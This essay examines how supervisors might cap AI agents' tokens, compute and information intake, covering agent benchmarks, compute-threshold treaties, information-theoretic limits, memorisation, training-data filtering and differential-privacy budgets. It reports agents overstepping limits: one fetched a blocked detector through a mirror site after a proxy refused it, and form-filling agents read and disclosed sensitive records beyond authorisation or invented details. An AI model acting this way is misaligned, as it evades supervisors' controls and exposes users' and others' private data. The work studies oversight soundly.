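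Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best overall. On the search job it scored 0.499 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 82 percent of the 0.609 it scored when it judged a sample of 1,000 items one at a time. The reported cost was $26.28, while judging every item separately would have cost an estimated $17,273, about 657 times as much. On the listings job it kept more than 95 percent of its score at about 1/889 of the cost. The paper's cost formula counts only tokens, so these ratios probably overstate the savings somewhat. If the graphics processor had cost another $20, the first ratio would have been about 373.

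The researchers ran each of ten models twice on each of the three jobs. In 48 of the 60 runs, the score fell below the 95 percent confidence interval for the same model's one-at-a-time score. Only six runs kept at least 95 percent of that score.

The agents also did poorly against a simple baseline. A fixed script had the cheap model label random items until it had used 5 million tokens, then trained two small models on the labels. The stronger small model beat the agents in 31 of the 60 runs, and both models beat them in 21.

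The token cap explains only part of this. It stopped 21 runs, eight of which had not delivered a complete set of answers. When Sonthalia and colleagues repeated those 21 without a cut-off, the number of runs below the confidence interval fell only from 48 to 47. Some agents did improve a lot. On the third job, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect answer scores 1, Opus 5 rose from 0.713 to 0.929, above its one-at-a-time score. But an agent using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read the first 49 lines of a file, concluded that there were only 49 items, and stopped with almost 4.95 million tokens left.

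So a lack of skill at building programs, which is part of A in the formula, held most agents back. Better models could overcome this with the same budgets. But the three jobs suited the method because each required answering the same question millions of times. An agent with a single contract to review cannot spread the work of building a program over many uses, so a token cap limits it about as well as before.

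In one run, an agent found a detector that other people had partly trained on the test data, and downloaded it from a mirror site because the proxy had blocked the main one. The researchers discarded the run as contaminated and repeated it. Outside a benchmark, using a ready-made tool is usually sensible, and a token budget counts the few tokens used to find the tool but not the work other people did to make it.

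A finished program also remains usable after the budget for writing it runs out. If the agent may keep its files, it can start the next day's job with a full allowance and a program that already works. To keep the cap meaningful, a supervisor has to meter processor time as well as tokens, and decide which programs an agent may carry over.

### Lowering the threshold

Governments face the same problem when they set limits on training compute. Miotti (2023) proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of computing in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold to decide which general-purpose models face extra duties. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can revise that figure as technology changes (Article 51).

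Regulators would have to lower the threshold quickly. If efficiency improves by 6x a year, capabilities that need 10^25 FLOP today will need about 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 4.6 × 10^22 after three. The estimates above are too uncertain for regulators to base a timetable on them. A lower threshold also covers narrow or harmless models that use as much computing as dangerous ones, and it requires officials to monitor many more small computing centres. Barnett, who is also at MIRI, argues that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics processor were enough to train a dangerous model.

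Lowering the threshold for training does not restrict models that already exist. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. He also considers proving that a developer has deleted every copy an unsolved problem. He therefore prefers to prevent dangerous models from being trained, but this plan depends entirely on a threshold that becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

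### Limiting research as well

The other response is to limit A directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. The coalition would also restrict research that makes frontier AI more capable or that undermines verification.

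They pair the two because algorithms can keep improving under a cap on training. The two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart. If algorithms become 6x more efficient each year, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 after about 2.6 years, and a developer could then train for it without approval or monitoring. The same drop would take about 4.2 years at 3x a year and about 1.5 years at 20x.

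Research is much harder to limit than chips because using an idea does not deplete it. A smuggled chip adds one chip's worth of computing, but a better training method, once published anywhere, lets everyone who reads about it do more under the same cap. Barnett suggests that inspectors could track researchers and interview them about their work. He accepts that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, that states might not open classified programmes to inspectors, and that rules aimed at people would achieve far less if AI systems did the research. But the number of people who can advance the frontier is still fairly small, so a secret programme might find it hard to recruit them unnoticed.

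Scher and colleagues also list the drawbacks of their proposal. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, inspections might leak sensitive information, and some governments might abuse the powers the proposal creates. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting because they take the risk of human extinction very seriously. Someone who thinks that risk is small would have little reason to agree.

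Restrictions on research matter less if a cap on computing already slows research. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing to develop and test, and that their benefits did not show up in small experiments. A cap on computing would then slow algorithmic progress too.

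Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether AI progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of hardware. This could happen if AI systems improve AI software and the better software speeds up the next round of improvements. Limits on hardware would then not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.

Tadepalli models this loop with fixed computing power and a fixed number of human researchers. AI systems can do a share α of the tasks in AI research, and people have to do the rest. Because the tasks depend on one another, the human share limits total output even if effective compute is unlimited. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, output can reach at most about 6 times what the researchers could do alone when α is one half, and about 370 times when α is 0.9. Self-sustaining acceleration requires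 both efficiency and α to rise fast enough.

Acceleration occurred in 49 percent of his simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth by that rate, and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. However, the model covers only the computing that runs automated researchers, not the computing needed to train new models and test new ideas, which the Chicago review found to be the bottleneck.

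## Counting information as it is acquired

A supervisor can count information as it enters the agent, instead of capping the resources that information requires. This requires everything the agent receives to pass through a gate, a single point where a program records each item in a ledger and refuses further items once the total reaches the cap.

A limit on acquiring information is easier to enforce than a limit on using it, because an agent cannot apply or leak a document it never received.

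### Files, queries, bytes and bits

Files are the easiest unit to count. The gate needs only a log of what the agent has opened, and with it can let the agent reopen a file without counting it again. But a file can be any size. If someone packs fifty files into one archive, an agent limited to five openings can read all fifty by opening the archive once.

Queries are as easy to log and have much the same weakness, because an answer can range from a single word to a million rows. An agent can also piece together a whole table from many narrow answers that each look harmless.

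Counting bytes accounts for differences in size, though the same report may take up 30 kilobytes as plain text and 10 after compression. A byte count does give a firm upper limit, because a message of n bytes can take only 2^(8n) different values and so cannot convey more than 8n bits of information. This limit holds only if the gate counts everything the agent can observe, including file names, error messages and delays. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, point out that it is hard to stop a program's running time or power consumption from depending on secrets.

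Mutual information comes closest to measuring what the agent learns, but it is the hardest to calculate. It requires a probability for every possible content of a file, given what the agent already knows, and nobody has such probabilities for real documents. A language model can estimate them. It assigns a probability p to any text, and a suitable compression program can then encode that text in about −log₂ p bits. A gate could run a copy of the agent's model, with everything the agent has read so far in its context, and deduct this length from the budget for each new document. A file of 1,000 random digits would then use about 3,322 bits of the budget, even if the digits were useless.

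| Unit | What the gate needs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files | A log of openings | One file can hold any amount |
| Queries | A log of requests | One answer can hold any amount |
| Bytes | The length of everything the agent can observe | The count includes padding and things the agent already knew |
| Bits of mutual information | Probabilities for the contents, given what the agent knows | Someone has to model the agent's knowledge |

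### What observation adds to control

Bits have one advantage over files and queries, which is that theorems connect them to what an agent can achieve. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved such a theorem about control. They compare open-loop control, in which a controller acts without looking, with closed-loop control, in which it looks first. In both cases the aim is to reduce the entropy of some system, which means leaving the system in a more predictable state. If X is the state of the system before the action and C is the state of the controller after it has looked, then

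ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

where ΔH is the amount of entropy that the controller removes. Each bit it gathers removes at most one bit more than the best control without observation.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and an agent may either flip it or leave it alone. An agent that cannot see the switch cannot make its position any more predictable, so ΔH_open is zero. An agent that sees the switch gains 1 bit and can make sure it ends up off, which removes 1 bit of entropy. If the agent sees the switch through a camera that is right nine times in ten, it gains about 0.53 bits. It can then get the switch to end up off nine times in ten, which leaves about 0.47 bits of entropy. In both cases where the agent sees the switch, the entropy removed equals the information gained, which is the most the limit allows.

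If the agent also has a command that turns the switch off whatever its position, it can remove the whole bit without looking. Touchette and Lloyd note that a controller needs no information if it may use dissipative actions like this one, which send several starting states to the same final state. Computers offer many such actions. For example, an agent can overwrite a disk with zeros, leaving it in a perfectly predictable state, without knowing anything about its contents. A cap on acquisition therefore gives no protection against this kind of destruction.

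The term ΔH_open also needs some care. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines it as the most that open-loop control can remove from *any* starting distribution, which may be more than it can remove from the actual one. Suppose a file is equally likely to be on any of four servers, so its location has 2 bits of entropy. The agent has two commands:

- The first moves the file to server 1 if it is on server 1 or 2, and otherwise leaves it where it is.
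- The second moves the file to server 1 if it is on server 3 or 4, and otherwise moves it from 1 to 3 or from 2 to 4.

If the agent doesn't know where the file is, either command removes 0.5 bits of uncertainty and leaves 1.5. If the agent learns which pair of servers holds the file, it gains 1 bit and can always get the file to server 1, which removes all 2 bits. That is more than 0.5 + 1, but ΔH_open is 1, not 0.5, because the first command would have removed 1 bit without any observation if the file had been certain to start on server 1 or 2. The limit is therefore 2 bits, and it holds.

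The theorem covers a single round of looking and acting, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) makes clear. It also concerns entropy, which a supervisor may not care about. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to other cost measures, provided they are convex.

Touchette and Lloyd's other example is a chaotic system, where small uncertainties grow at every step. Suppose they double each time, adding 1 bit of entropy per step, and the agent has no action that shrinks them. To keep the system within a fixed range, the agent must gather at least 1 bit per step, so a cap of 1,000 bits would run out after about 1,000 steps. An agent can therefore use up a total cap on acquisition by keeping up with something that changes unpredictably, because what it learned earlier goes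 out of date, whereas it needs to learn an unchanging secret only once.

### What observation adds to guessing

For unchanging secrets, a theorem about guessing is more useful. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) describes a guesser's goal by a gain function g(w, x), the benefit of choosing w when the truth is x. For a password, the gain might be 1 for the right guess and 0 for any other. Other functions can reward a guess that is close or partly right, or allow several tries.

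Let V be the best expected gain before the agent observes anything, and V′ the best expected gain afterwards. If the observation has at most 2^k possible outcomes, and no gain is negative, then

V′ ≤ 2^k V.

The inequality holds because an agent without the observation can pick one of the 2^k outcomes at random and act as though it had seen it. With probability 1/2^k it picks the outcome it would have seen, and does as well as an agent that saw it. The rest of the time it gains at least zero. So V is at least V′/2^k, which rearranges to the inequality.

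An agent that has observed nothing guesses a random 40-bit secret with probability 2^−40, about one in a trillion. After it observes 10 bits, the probability is at most 2^−30, about one in a billion. After 40 bits, the limit is 1, which the agent achieves if the observation contains the secret.

A supervisor can use this bound without knowing what the agent wants, what it believes or how well it reasons. The bound also covers secrets that seem unrelated to the observation. Alvim and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which someone who knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can learn his height from statistics about Lithuanian women. They prove that such a leak cannot exceed the capacity of the observation, whatever correlations people later discover.

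The value of k has to come from the number of possible outcomes, because an average number of bits can greatly understate how much a message helps an agent guess a secret. Suppose a message contains the whole 40-bit secret one time in a hundred and is blank otherwise. Its mutual information with the secret is only 0.4 bits, but an agent that reads it can guess the secret with a probability of about 1 percent, over eight billion times the limit obtained by setting k to 0.4. The message has more than 2^40 possible outcomes, so the theorem correctly guarantees no protection.

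Counting outcomes can also give a much lower total than counting queries. Take an agent that makes up to 999 tries at the safe's four-digit code and then one last guess. Because it stops at the first success, it can see only 1,000 different histories, which are success on one of the 999 tries or failure on all of them. The theorem therefore limits its chance of opening the safe to 1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten, which is exactly what 1,000 tries achieve. Counting one bit per try, since each try has two possible results, would give 999 bits and a useless bound.

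The assumption about negative gains matters too. Suppose an agent bets on a coin, winning $1 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. Without information its best expected gain is zero. With one bit it wins $1 every time, and no multiple of zero equals one. The argument above fails because acting on a wrongly imagined outcome now costs money. Adding $1 to every payoff restores the theorem, since the expected gain then rises from $1 to $2, but the ratio depends on the amount added. (The usual definitions also assume that the sets of secrets and outcomes are finite, as *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) notes. Any message of limited length meets this condition for outcomes.)

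The bound helps only against goals that an agent is very unlikely to achieve without information. If an agent already has a one-in-a-thousand chance, 10 bits could make success certain. For a 128-bit secret, even 80 bits of observation leave the agent at most a 2^−48 chance of guessing it.

### Why bits do not measure worth

A ratio can also hide how much is at stake. Alvim and colleagues describe a database of random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users, from which a leak reveals one randomly chosen user's password. For an attacker who wants the entire database, the chance of success rises from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990, which is still negligible. For an attacker who wants any one account, it rises from about one in a thousand to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 2^10, so the leak measures 10 bits in either case.

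No single number can rank sources of information by their usefulness for every goal, as the statistician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s. One source is at least as good as another for every goal and every starting belief exactly when someone could produce the second source's output by processing the first's, perhaps adding random noise. In many pairs, neither source's output can be produced from the other's in this way, so neither source is better for every goal.

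For example, suppose a detective has three equally likely suspects, two men and a woman, and can get one of two reports. The clearance report names one of the two innocent suspects, picked at random. The laboratory report gives the result of an unreliable test of the culprit's sex, which comes back "male" with probability 2/3 if the culprit is a man and 1/4 if it is the woman.

| | No report | Clearance report | Laboratory report |
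| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual information with the culprit's identity | 0 bits | 0.58 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Chance of naming the culprit | 33% | 50% | 47% |
| Chance of naming the culprit's sex | 67% | 67% | 69% |

The clearance report supplies about five times as many bits and is at least as good for naming the culprit, whatever the detective suspected beforehand. But it is worthless to a detective who starts with equal suspicions and only wants to know the culprit's sex, while the laboratory report helps a little. Any single number would have to rank one report above the other, so it would be wrong for one of the two goals.

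For most office work, a cap on total bits is either too low to work with or too high to protect anything in particular, because important secrets are short. A 128-bit key takes up 16 bytes, while 10,000 novels take up around 5 gigabytes. The 4,000-token document from earlier has about 16,000 characters, or 128,000 bits if each character takes a byte, so an allowance large enough for that document is also large enough for a thousand keys. A cap low enough to protect a single key would let the agent read no more than a line or so of text.

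Economists face a related problem when they value data, and they often use cost instead. The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring economies, treats data as an asset and generally values it by what it cost to produce. Accountants can find that figure in wage bills and invoices, without knowing who will read the data or why. An agent's budget based on cost would go wrong in the opposite way to one based on bits. A computer generates a key for a tiny fraction of a cent, so an agent could acquire every key in a company and use almost none of its budget, while a set of harmless satellite images that cost $1 million would use it up.

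### How little a capable reasoner might need

A cap on acquisition may also be looser than it seems if the agent is very good at drawing conclusions. In his 2008 essay "That Alien Message", Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people greatly underestimate how much an ideal reasoner could infer from a little evidence. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite.

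The gain theorem doesn't rule this out. If a reasoner gives the correct law of physics a starting probability of 2^−300, the theorem requires at least 300 bits before the reasoner can be certain. That is less than a line of text, and three frames of video can easily contain millions of bits.

Hardly any of the bits in the video help to choose between laws. For an apple falling one metre, the predictions of Newton's theory and general relativity differ by less than one part in a hundred million, which is far less than the width of a pixel. The frames therefore provide essentially no information about which of the two is right, and a reasoner would need some other basis for preferring general relativity. Three frames also fit countless other laws, as well as an animated apple that follows no physical law. Yudkowsky's wording avoids part of this objection, because considering a hypothesis takes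 no evidence, but an agent that considers a trillion hypotheses still needs evidence to decide which one to act on.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about starting beliefs. If simple laws deserve a high probability in advance, a good reasoner needs little evidence to settle on one. But 10 bits of information about a randomly chosen password raise any reasoner's chance of guessing it by a factor of 1,024, however clever the reasoner is. So a cap on acquisition is most dependable for arbitrary facts that the agent cannot work out from anything else, such as passwords, names and dates, and least dependable for general principles.

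Mathematics is an extreme case. In some encryption systems, the public key completely determines the private key, so an agent that has read the public key lacks only the computing power to work out the private key. If it somehow succeeded, the ledger would record no new information.

### What a model already holds

An agent also starts with whatever its model learned in training, so the gate counts additions to an unknown starting amount. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how large that amount can be. They trained small language models on sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can only memorise them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

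They then measured how much shorter each sequence became when they compressed it using the trained model, and added up the savings. As they increased the number of sequences, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average across models only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra space did not hold more memorized data.

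At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is equivalent to 225,000 documents of 128,000 bits each. An agent capped at reading ten documents therefore adds very little to what it might already know.

This figure is an extrapolation, since the models in the random-token tests had at most 20 million parameters. Other methods give lower figures. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of around 2 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 in a test with random labels. Each experiment measures how much a model stored, not the most it could store, since training may not find the most efficient way to encode the data.

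No one can read off which facts a model holds, either. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Spread evenly, a capacity of 29 billion bits is about 0.002 bits per token, so the model can't have kept most of its training text word for word. In their experiments on ordinary text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then relied increasingly on general patterns. That makes it hard to test whether a model has seen a typical document, although it may still remember an unusual or frequently repeated one.

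This also affects the gain theorem, because V includes the model's existing knowledge. If a model memorised the safe's code during training, its chance of opening the safe starts at 100 percent, so the gate cannot protect the safe.

### Limits that depend on earlier reading

Since a total in bits can't show which information matters, most working limits use labels instead. One example is the Chinese Wall policy, which David Brewer and Michael Nash described in 1989 for consultants who advise competing companies. It sorts files by company, and companies by line of business. A consultant may start with any company's file, but after reading one bank's file, they may not read any other bank's. They may still read an oil company's file.

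Each consultant therefore has an allowance of one company per line of business, and choosing one rules out its competitors. The policy treats any two competitors' files as a harmful combination, so nobody has to measure information or predict which combinations of facts would do harm. It therefore also forbids many harmless combinations, such as comparing the opening hours in two banks' files.

When the policy is applied to AI agents, it needs at least as many agents as the largest line of business has companies. Five agents can cover five banks, but they must not be able to pool what they read. The policy therefore has to restrict what they write as well, since one agent might otherwise leave notes on its bank in a file that another may open. A supervisor can start a new agent from a clean copy more easily than a firm can hire a consultant who has never worked for a bank. But a clean copy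 is free only of what earlier agents read on the job. If the model was trained on files from one of the banks, every copy starts with that bank's information.

### Filtering what a model learns in training

Developers can reduce that opening balance by filtering a model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with text related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

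Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the topic. They did no better than chance on a test that made them judge each possible answer separately, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly weakened those other safeguards.

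This resistance has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and a determined group could use much more computing time. The tests also used multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology, so they measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to make anything.

Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models answered well because they could read the facts they hadn't learned in training. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, did reduce the scores of models given the abstracts. No combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied abstracts.

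How serious this weakness is depends on who controls what the model can look up. As O'Brien and colleagues remark, anyone who can find the right passage for the model could also just read it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can even make use of the weakness by connecting the model to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. The filter then limits what the model knows at the start, and the access control limits what it acquires later. Neither is much use alone, because an unfiltered model may already know the answer, and a filtered model with open access to the web can look it up.

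### When the permitted sources are not enough

Agents that run into a limit may also look for a way around it. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fill in forms on websites, such as a job application or a request to return a purchase. The user gave each agent a summary document to work from, but the agent could also access more sensitive records, such as the user's order history and payment details. The form asked for something that the summary lacked. It also had optional fields, with friendly advice suggesting that extra details would speed things up. The text contained no instruction to break any rule.

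A person might leave the missing field blank, but the agents often searched the sensitive records for the answer and then put other information from those records into the optional fields. Cheong and colleagues tested six main models in three agent programs on four kinds of form. They scored each successful form for how much unauthorized information it revealed about the user and, separately, about other people, such as family members. The scores averaged 36 percent of the maximum for the user and 39 percent for other people.

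Agents usually searched less when they were given the missing item. On the medical form, GPT 5.4 opened about 58 percent of the sensitive sources when the summary was incomplete and 17 percent when it was complete. The travel form was an exception. Several agents filled in as little as possible when the summary was incomplete, but with a complete one they finished the required fields easily, then followed the website's advice and filled in the optional fields from sensitive records. A generous allowance therefore does not always stop an agent from exceeding it.

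On the job application, three of the models instead invented an email address in every run because the summary lacked one. This revealed nothing private, but every application failed. Cheong and colleagues suggest that agents make up an item when its format is easy to guess and search for it when the format is hard to guess, as with an insurance number.

Telling the agents which sources they could use helped only partly. Across all the tests, strict instructions raised the share of runs that succeeded without revealing anything unauthorized from 10 to 23 percent, and agents given these instructions completed only 30 percent of their tasks. On the medical form, the instructions stopped unauthorized disclosure entirely, yet the agents still opened many of the sensitive records. This unauthorized reading would appear in a log of what the agents acquired but not in a log of what they disclosed.

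Cheong and colleagues had more success with a separate model that checked each form just before the agent submitted it and cleared optional fields whose contents did not come from the summary. In a test with three models, the average score for revealing the user's information fell from 32.4 to 1.2 percent with no loss in completed tasks. But by then the agent had already read the sensitive records, which remained in its working text. Preventing that would require putting the records behind the gate, for instance by logging the agent out of the user's account. The agent would also need permission to leave a field blank or ask the user, since otherwise it might invent an answer.

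## Counting each use of information

A limit on acquisition no longer protects a sensitive record once an agent has read it. A supervisor can instead keep the records behind the gate and let the agent ask questions about them. The agent receives only the answers, and the ledger counts each one against a budget. Statisticians have studied this arrangement for decades, because census offices and hospitals want to publish facts about groups without revealing facts about the people in them. Their method is the clearest working example of a budget on something that anyone could copy.

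### Why a limit on the number of questions fails

Two questions may be enough to reveal private information, so the obvious budget, a cap on the number of questions, may not protect it. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an attacker who asks for the average salary of everyone in a dataset, then for the average of everyone except the person with ID 1234. Neither average alone reveals anyone's salary, but together they can reveal that person's. If all 50 employees earn $60,000 on average and the other 49 earn $59,000, the totals are $3,000,000 and $2,891,000, so employee 1234 earns $109,000.

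The gate could give approximate answers instead. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, worked out how approximate the answers have to be. Their database is a list of n bits, which could record whether each of n patients has a certain disease. A user picks a group of patients and asks how many of them have it.

Suppose every answer is within E of the true count. An attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for a list of bits that fits all the answers to within E. Any such list contains at most 4E mistakes. Let w be the number of patients who have the disease but whom the list marks as healthy. The true count for this group is w and the list's count is zero. Both are within E of the gate's answer, so w is at most 2E. By the same argument, the list marks at most 2E healthy patients as ill. With 1,000 patients and answers that are never off by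 more than 5, the attacker classifies at least 980 patients correctly.

It is impossible to ask about every possible group drawn from 1,000 patients, because that would take 2^1000 questions. Dinur and Nissim also found a method that needs far fewer questions and a manageable amount of computing. To defeat it, the errors must be at least on the order of √n, where n is the number of patients, or about 1,000 for a million patients. Dwork and Nissim write in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that the administrator must therefore either keep the number of questions well below the number of records or add enough noise to make the database almost useless. They point out that limiting questions becomes realistic as databases grow.

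*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a warning from a textbook by Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy". A useful ledger therefore has to track both the number and the accuracy of the answers the gate gives.

### A charge for each answer

Differential privacy provides a charge that depends on accuracy. The gate adds random noise, so the same question about the same data can produce different answers. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. A procedure Q is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

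P(Q(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(Q(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Epsilon (ε), the privacy loss, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions, and it is zero in the simplest version. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, the probability can change by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11.

A count is the easiest case because adding or removing one patient changes the number of patients with a disease by at most 1. The gate can achieve a chosen ε by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, which has a sharp peak at zero. At ε = 0.1, the answer is off by 10 on average. An error of that size hardly matters for a count of 40,000 but makes a count of 3 useless.

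Under the composition rule, charges add up. If one answer has a privacy loss of ε₁ and another answer from the same data has ε₂, the two together have a privacy loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂, and any δs add up too. When δ is zero, this is because the noise in the two answers is independent, so the two factors multiply, and e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂). The rule still holds if the analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer.

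Suppose a hospital sets a total ε of 1 for its records and counts 0.1 toward that total for each use. An attacker initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a particular person's record is in the data. The last column below gives the highest probability that the answers could justify.

| Uses | Total ε | Largest change in probability | Attacker's suspicion, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
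| 0 | 0 | none | 50% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.65 times | 62% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.72 times | 73% |

After ten uses the gate blocks further questions, even though the records are intact and an eleventh answer would be as accurate as the first. The ledger subtracts as a token budget does, but the balance is the risk the hospital will still accept. Risk rises gradually past the cap, from a factor of 2.72 to 3.00 with an eleventh use, and the hospital could have chosen 3.00 as its limit instead.

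Only new computations on the records count as uses. Once an answer is released, anyone can copy it, publish it or combine it with other answers without raising ε, because the guarantee already covers everything people can work out from it. The budget therefore limits how often anyone uses the confidential records, while the answers remain non-rival.

### Privacy beside processors and memory

A company may train thousands of models a week on its customers' data. Each model, like an answer to a query, may reveal something about those customers. Luo and colleagues built PrivateKube to manage how much the models reveal in total. It extends Kubernetes, a widely used program that assigns jobs to computers, to allocate privacy budget as a resource alongside processors and memory.

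PrivateKube divides a stream of data into blocks, such as one block for each day, and each block has its own budget. A training job submits a claim that lists the blocks it needs and the ε it wants from each. The scheduler grants the whole claim or nothing, because a model trained with too little ε may be too inaccurate to use. It also releases each block's budget gradually, so that early jobs do not take everything. For every block,

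total ε = locked + unlocked + allocated + consumed.

When the consumed part equals the total, PrivateKube removes the block from the list of resources.

A processor becomes available again when a job ends, but the privacy budget the job used does not. Whoever received the finished model can still compare it with models released later, even if the company deletes its own copy.

New data brings new budget. Suppose each day's block of data has a budget of 1, and the company trains one model a day on the latest ten days of data at an ε of 0.1. Each block contributes to ten models, so its budget runs out just as it becomes too old to use. The company can continue indefinitely, but it cannot train a second daily model of the same kind.

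This arrangement protects what a person did on any one day. Someone who uses the service daily has data in every block, and the total privacy budget used across those blocks keeps growing. PrivateKube can also protect everything a user contributes, but Luo and colleagues note that this is hard to sustain when new models keep training on new data from the same people.

PrivateKube chooses fairly among competing jobs by favouring the one whose largest request from any single block is smallest. Suppose three blocks each have a budget of 1. Job A requests 0.6 from every block, while jobs B, C and D each request 0.7 from a different block. If the whole budget is unlocked, the scheduler picks A, which leaves 0.4 in each block, too little for any of the other jobs. Picking B, C and D would have completed three jobs instead of one.

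*DPack* (Tholoniat, Cidon and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats scheduling as a packing problem, aiming to fit in as many jobs as possible. Finding the best packing is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so DPack uses an approximation. On a synthetic workload based on records from an Alibaba computing cluster, it completed 1.3 to 1.7 times as many jobs as PrivateKube's method. But it was less fair, serving only 60 percent of the jobs that asked for no more than their fair share, compared with 90 percent for PrivateKube's method.

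DPack also gains from a better composition rule. Adding up epsilons assumes that every answer reveals as much as it possibly could. That is very unlikely over many answers with independent noise. Rényi accounting keeps track of the range of possible losses and converts the total into an ordinary ε at the end. For noise that follows a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve, each use has a charge ρ (rho). These charges add up, and after m uses the privacy loss is at most

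ε = mρ + 2√(mρ ln(1/δ)).

If ρ is 0.0005 and δ is one in a million, one use has an ε of about 0.17. A hundred uses have an ε of about 1.7, whereas simple addition would give almost 17. When ρ is small, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of uses. The noise and the answers are the same under both rules, so the ledger records a proven upper bound on the risk, which may be far above the actual risk.

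None of this forces a job to stay within the budget. Luo and colleagues assume that programmers add the noise correctly and that a job does not read the data when the scheduler refuses its claim. The records would need stronger protection from an AI agent that can write and run its own code.

### The 2020 US census

The United States applied a privacy budget to its 2020 census. The first detailed product of that census was a file for drawing voting districts, with counts by race, ethnicity and voting age for areas as small as a city block. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) gives the settings for test versions of this file, and the Census Bureau (2021) later announced the final settings.

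| Version | ε for people | ε for housing | Total ε | Largest change in probability, e^ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First four test versions | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 times |
| April 2021 test version | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 199,000 times |
| Published file | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 328 million times |

A factor of 328 million could turn a one-in-a-million suspicion into near certainty, so the formal guarantee rules out very little. The noise may still protect people much better than the guarantee requires. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes the actual protection at such high values as "harder to know".

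The bureau raised the budget because people who use census data wanted more accuracy for tribal areas, small towns and racial groups. *Census TopDown* (2022) compares the process to a fiscal budget, divided among particular questions and levels of geography. The demands conflict because, as *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) explains, redistricting benefits when more of the budget goes to the smallest areas and to detail about race, while population estimates benefit when more goes to larger areas and to detail about age. A budget is a weak limit if the people who want to use more can keep raising it, and the committee that set this cap was also responsible for the usefulness of the data. In October 2022 it approved settings for another product, with more than 7.5 billion statistics, and the Census Bureau reported that these again included small increases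 in response to users' requests.

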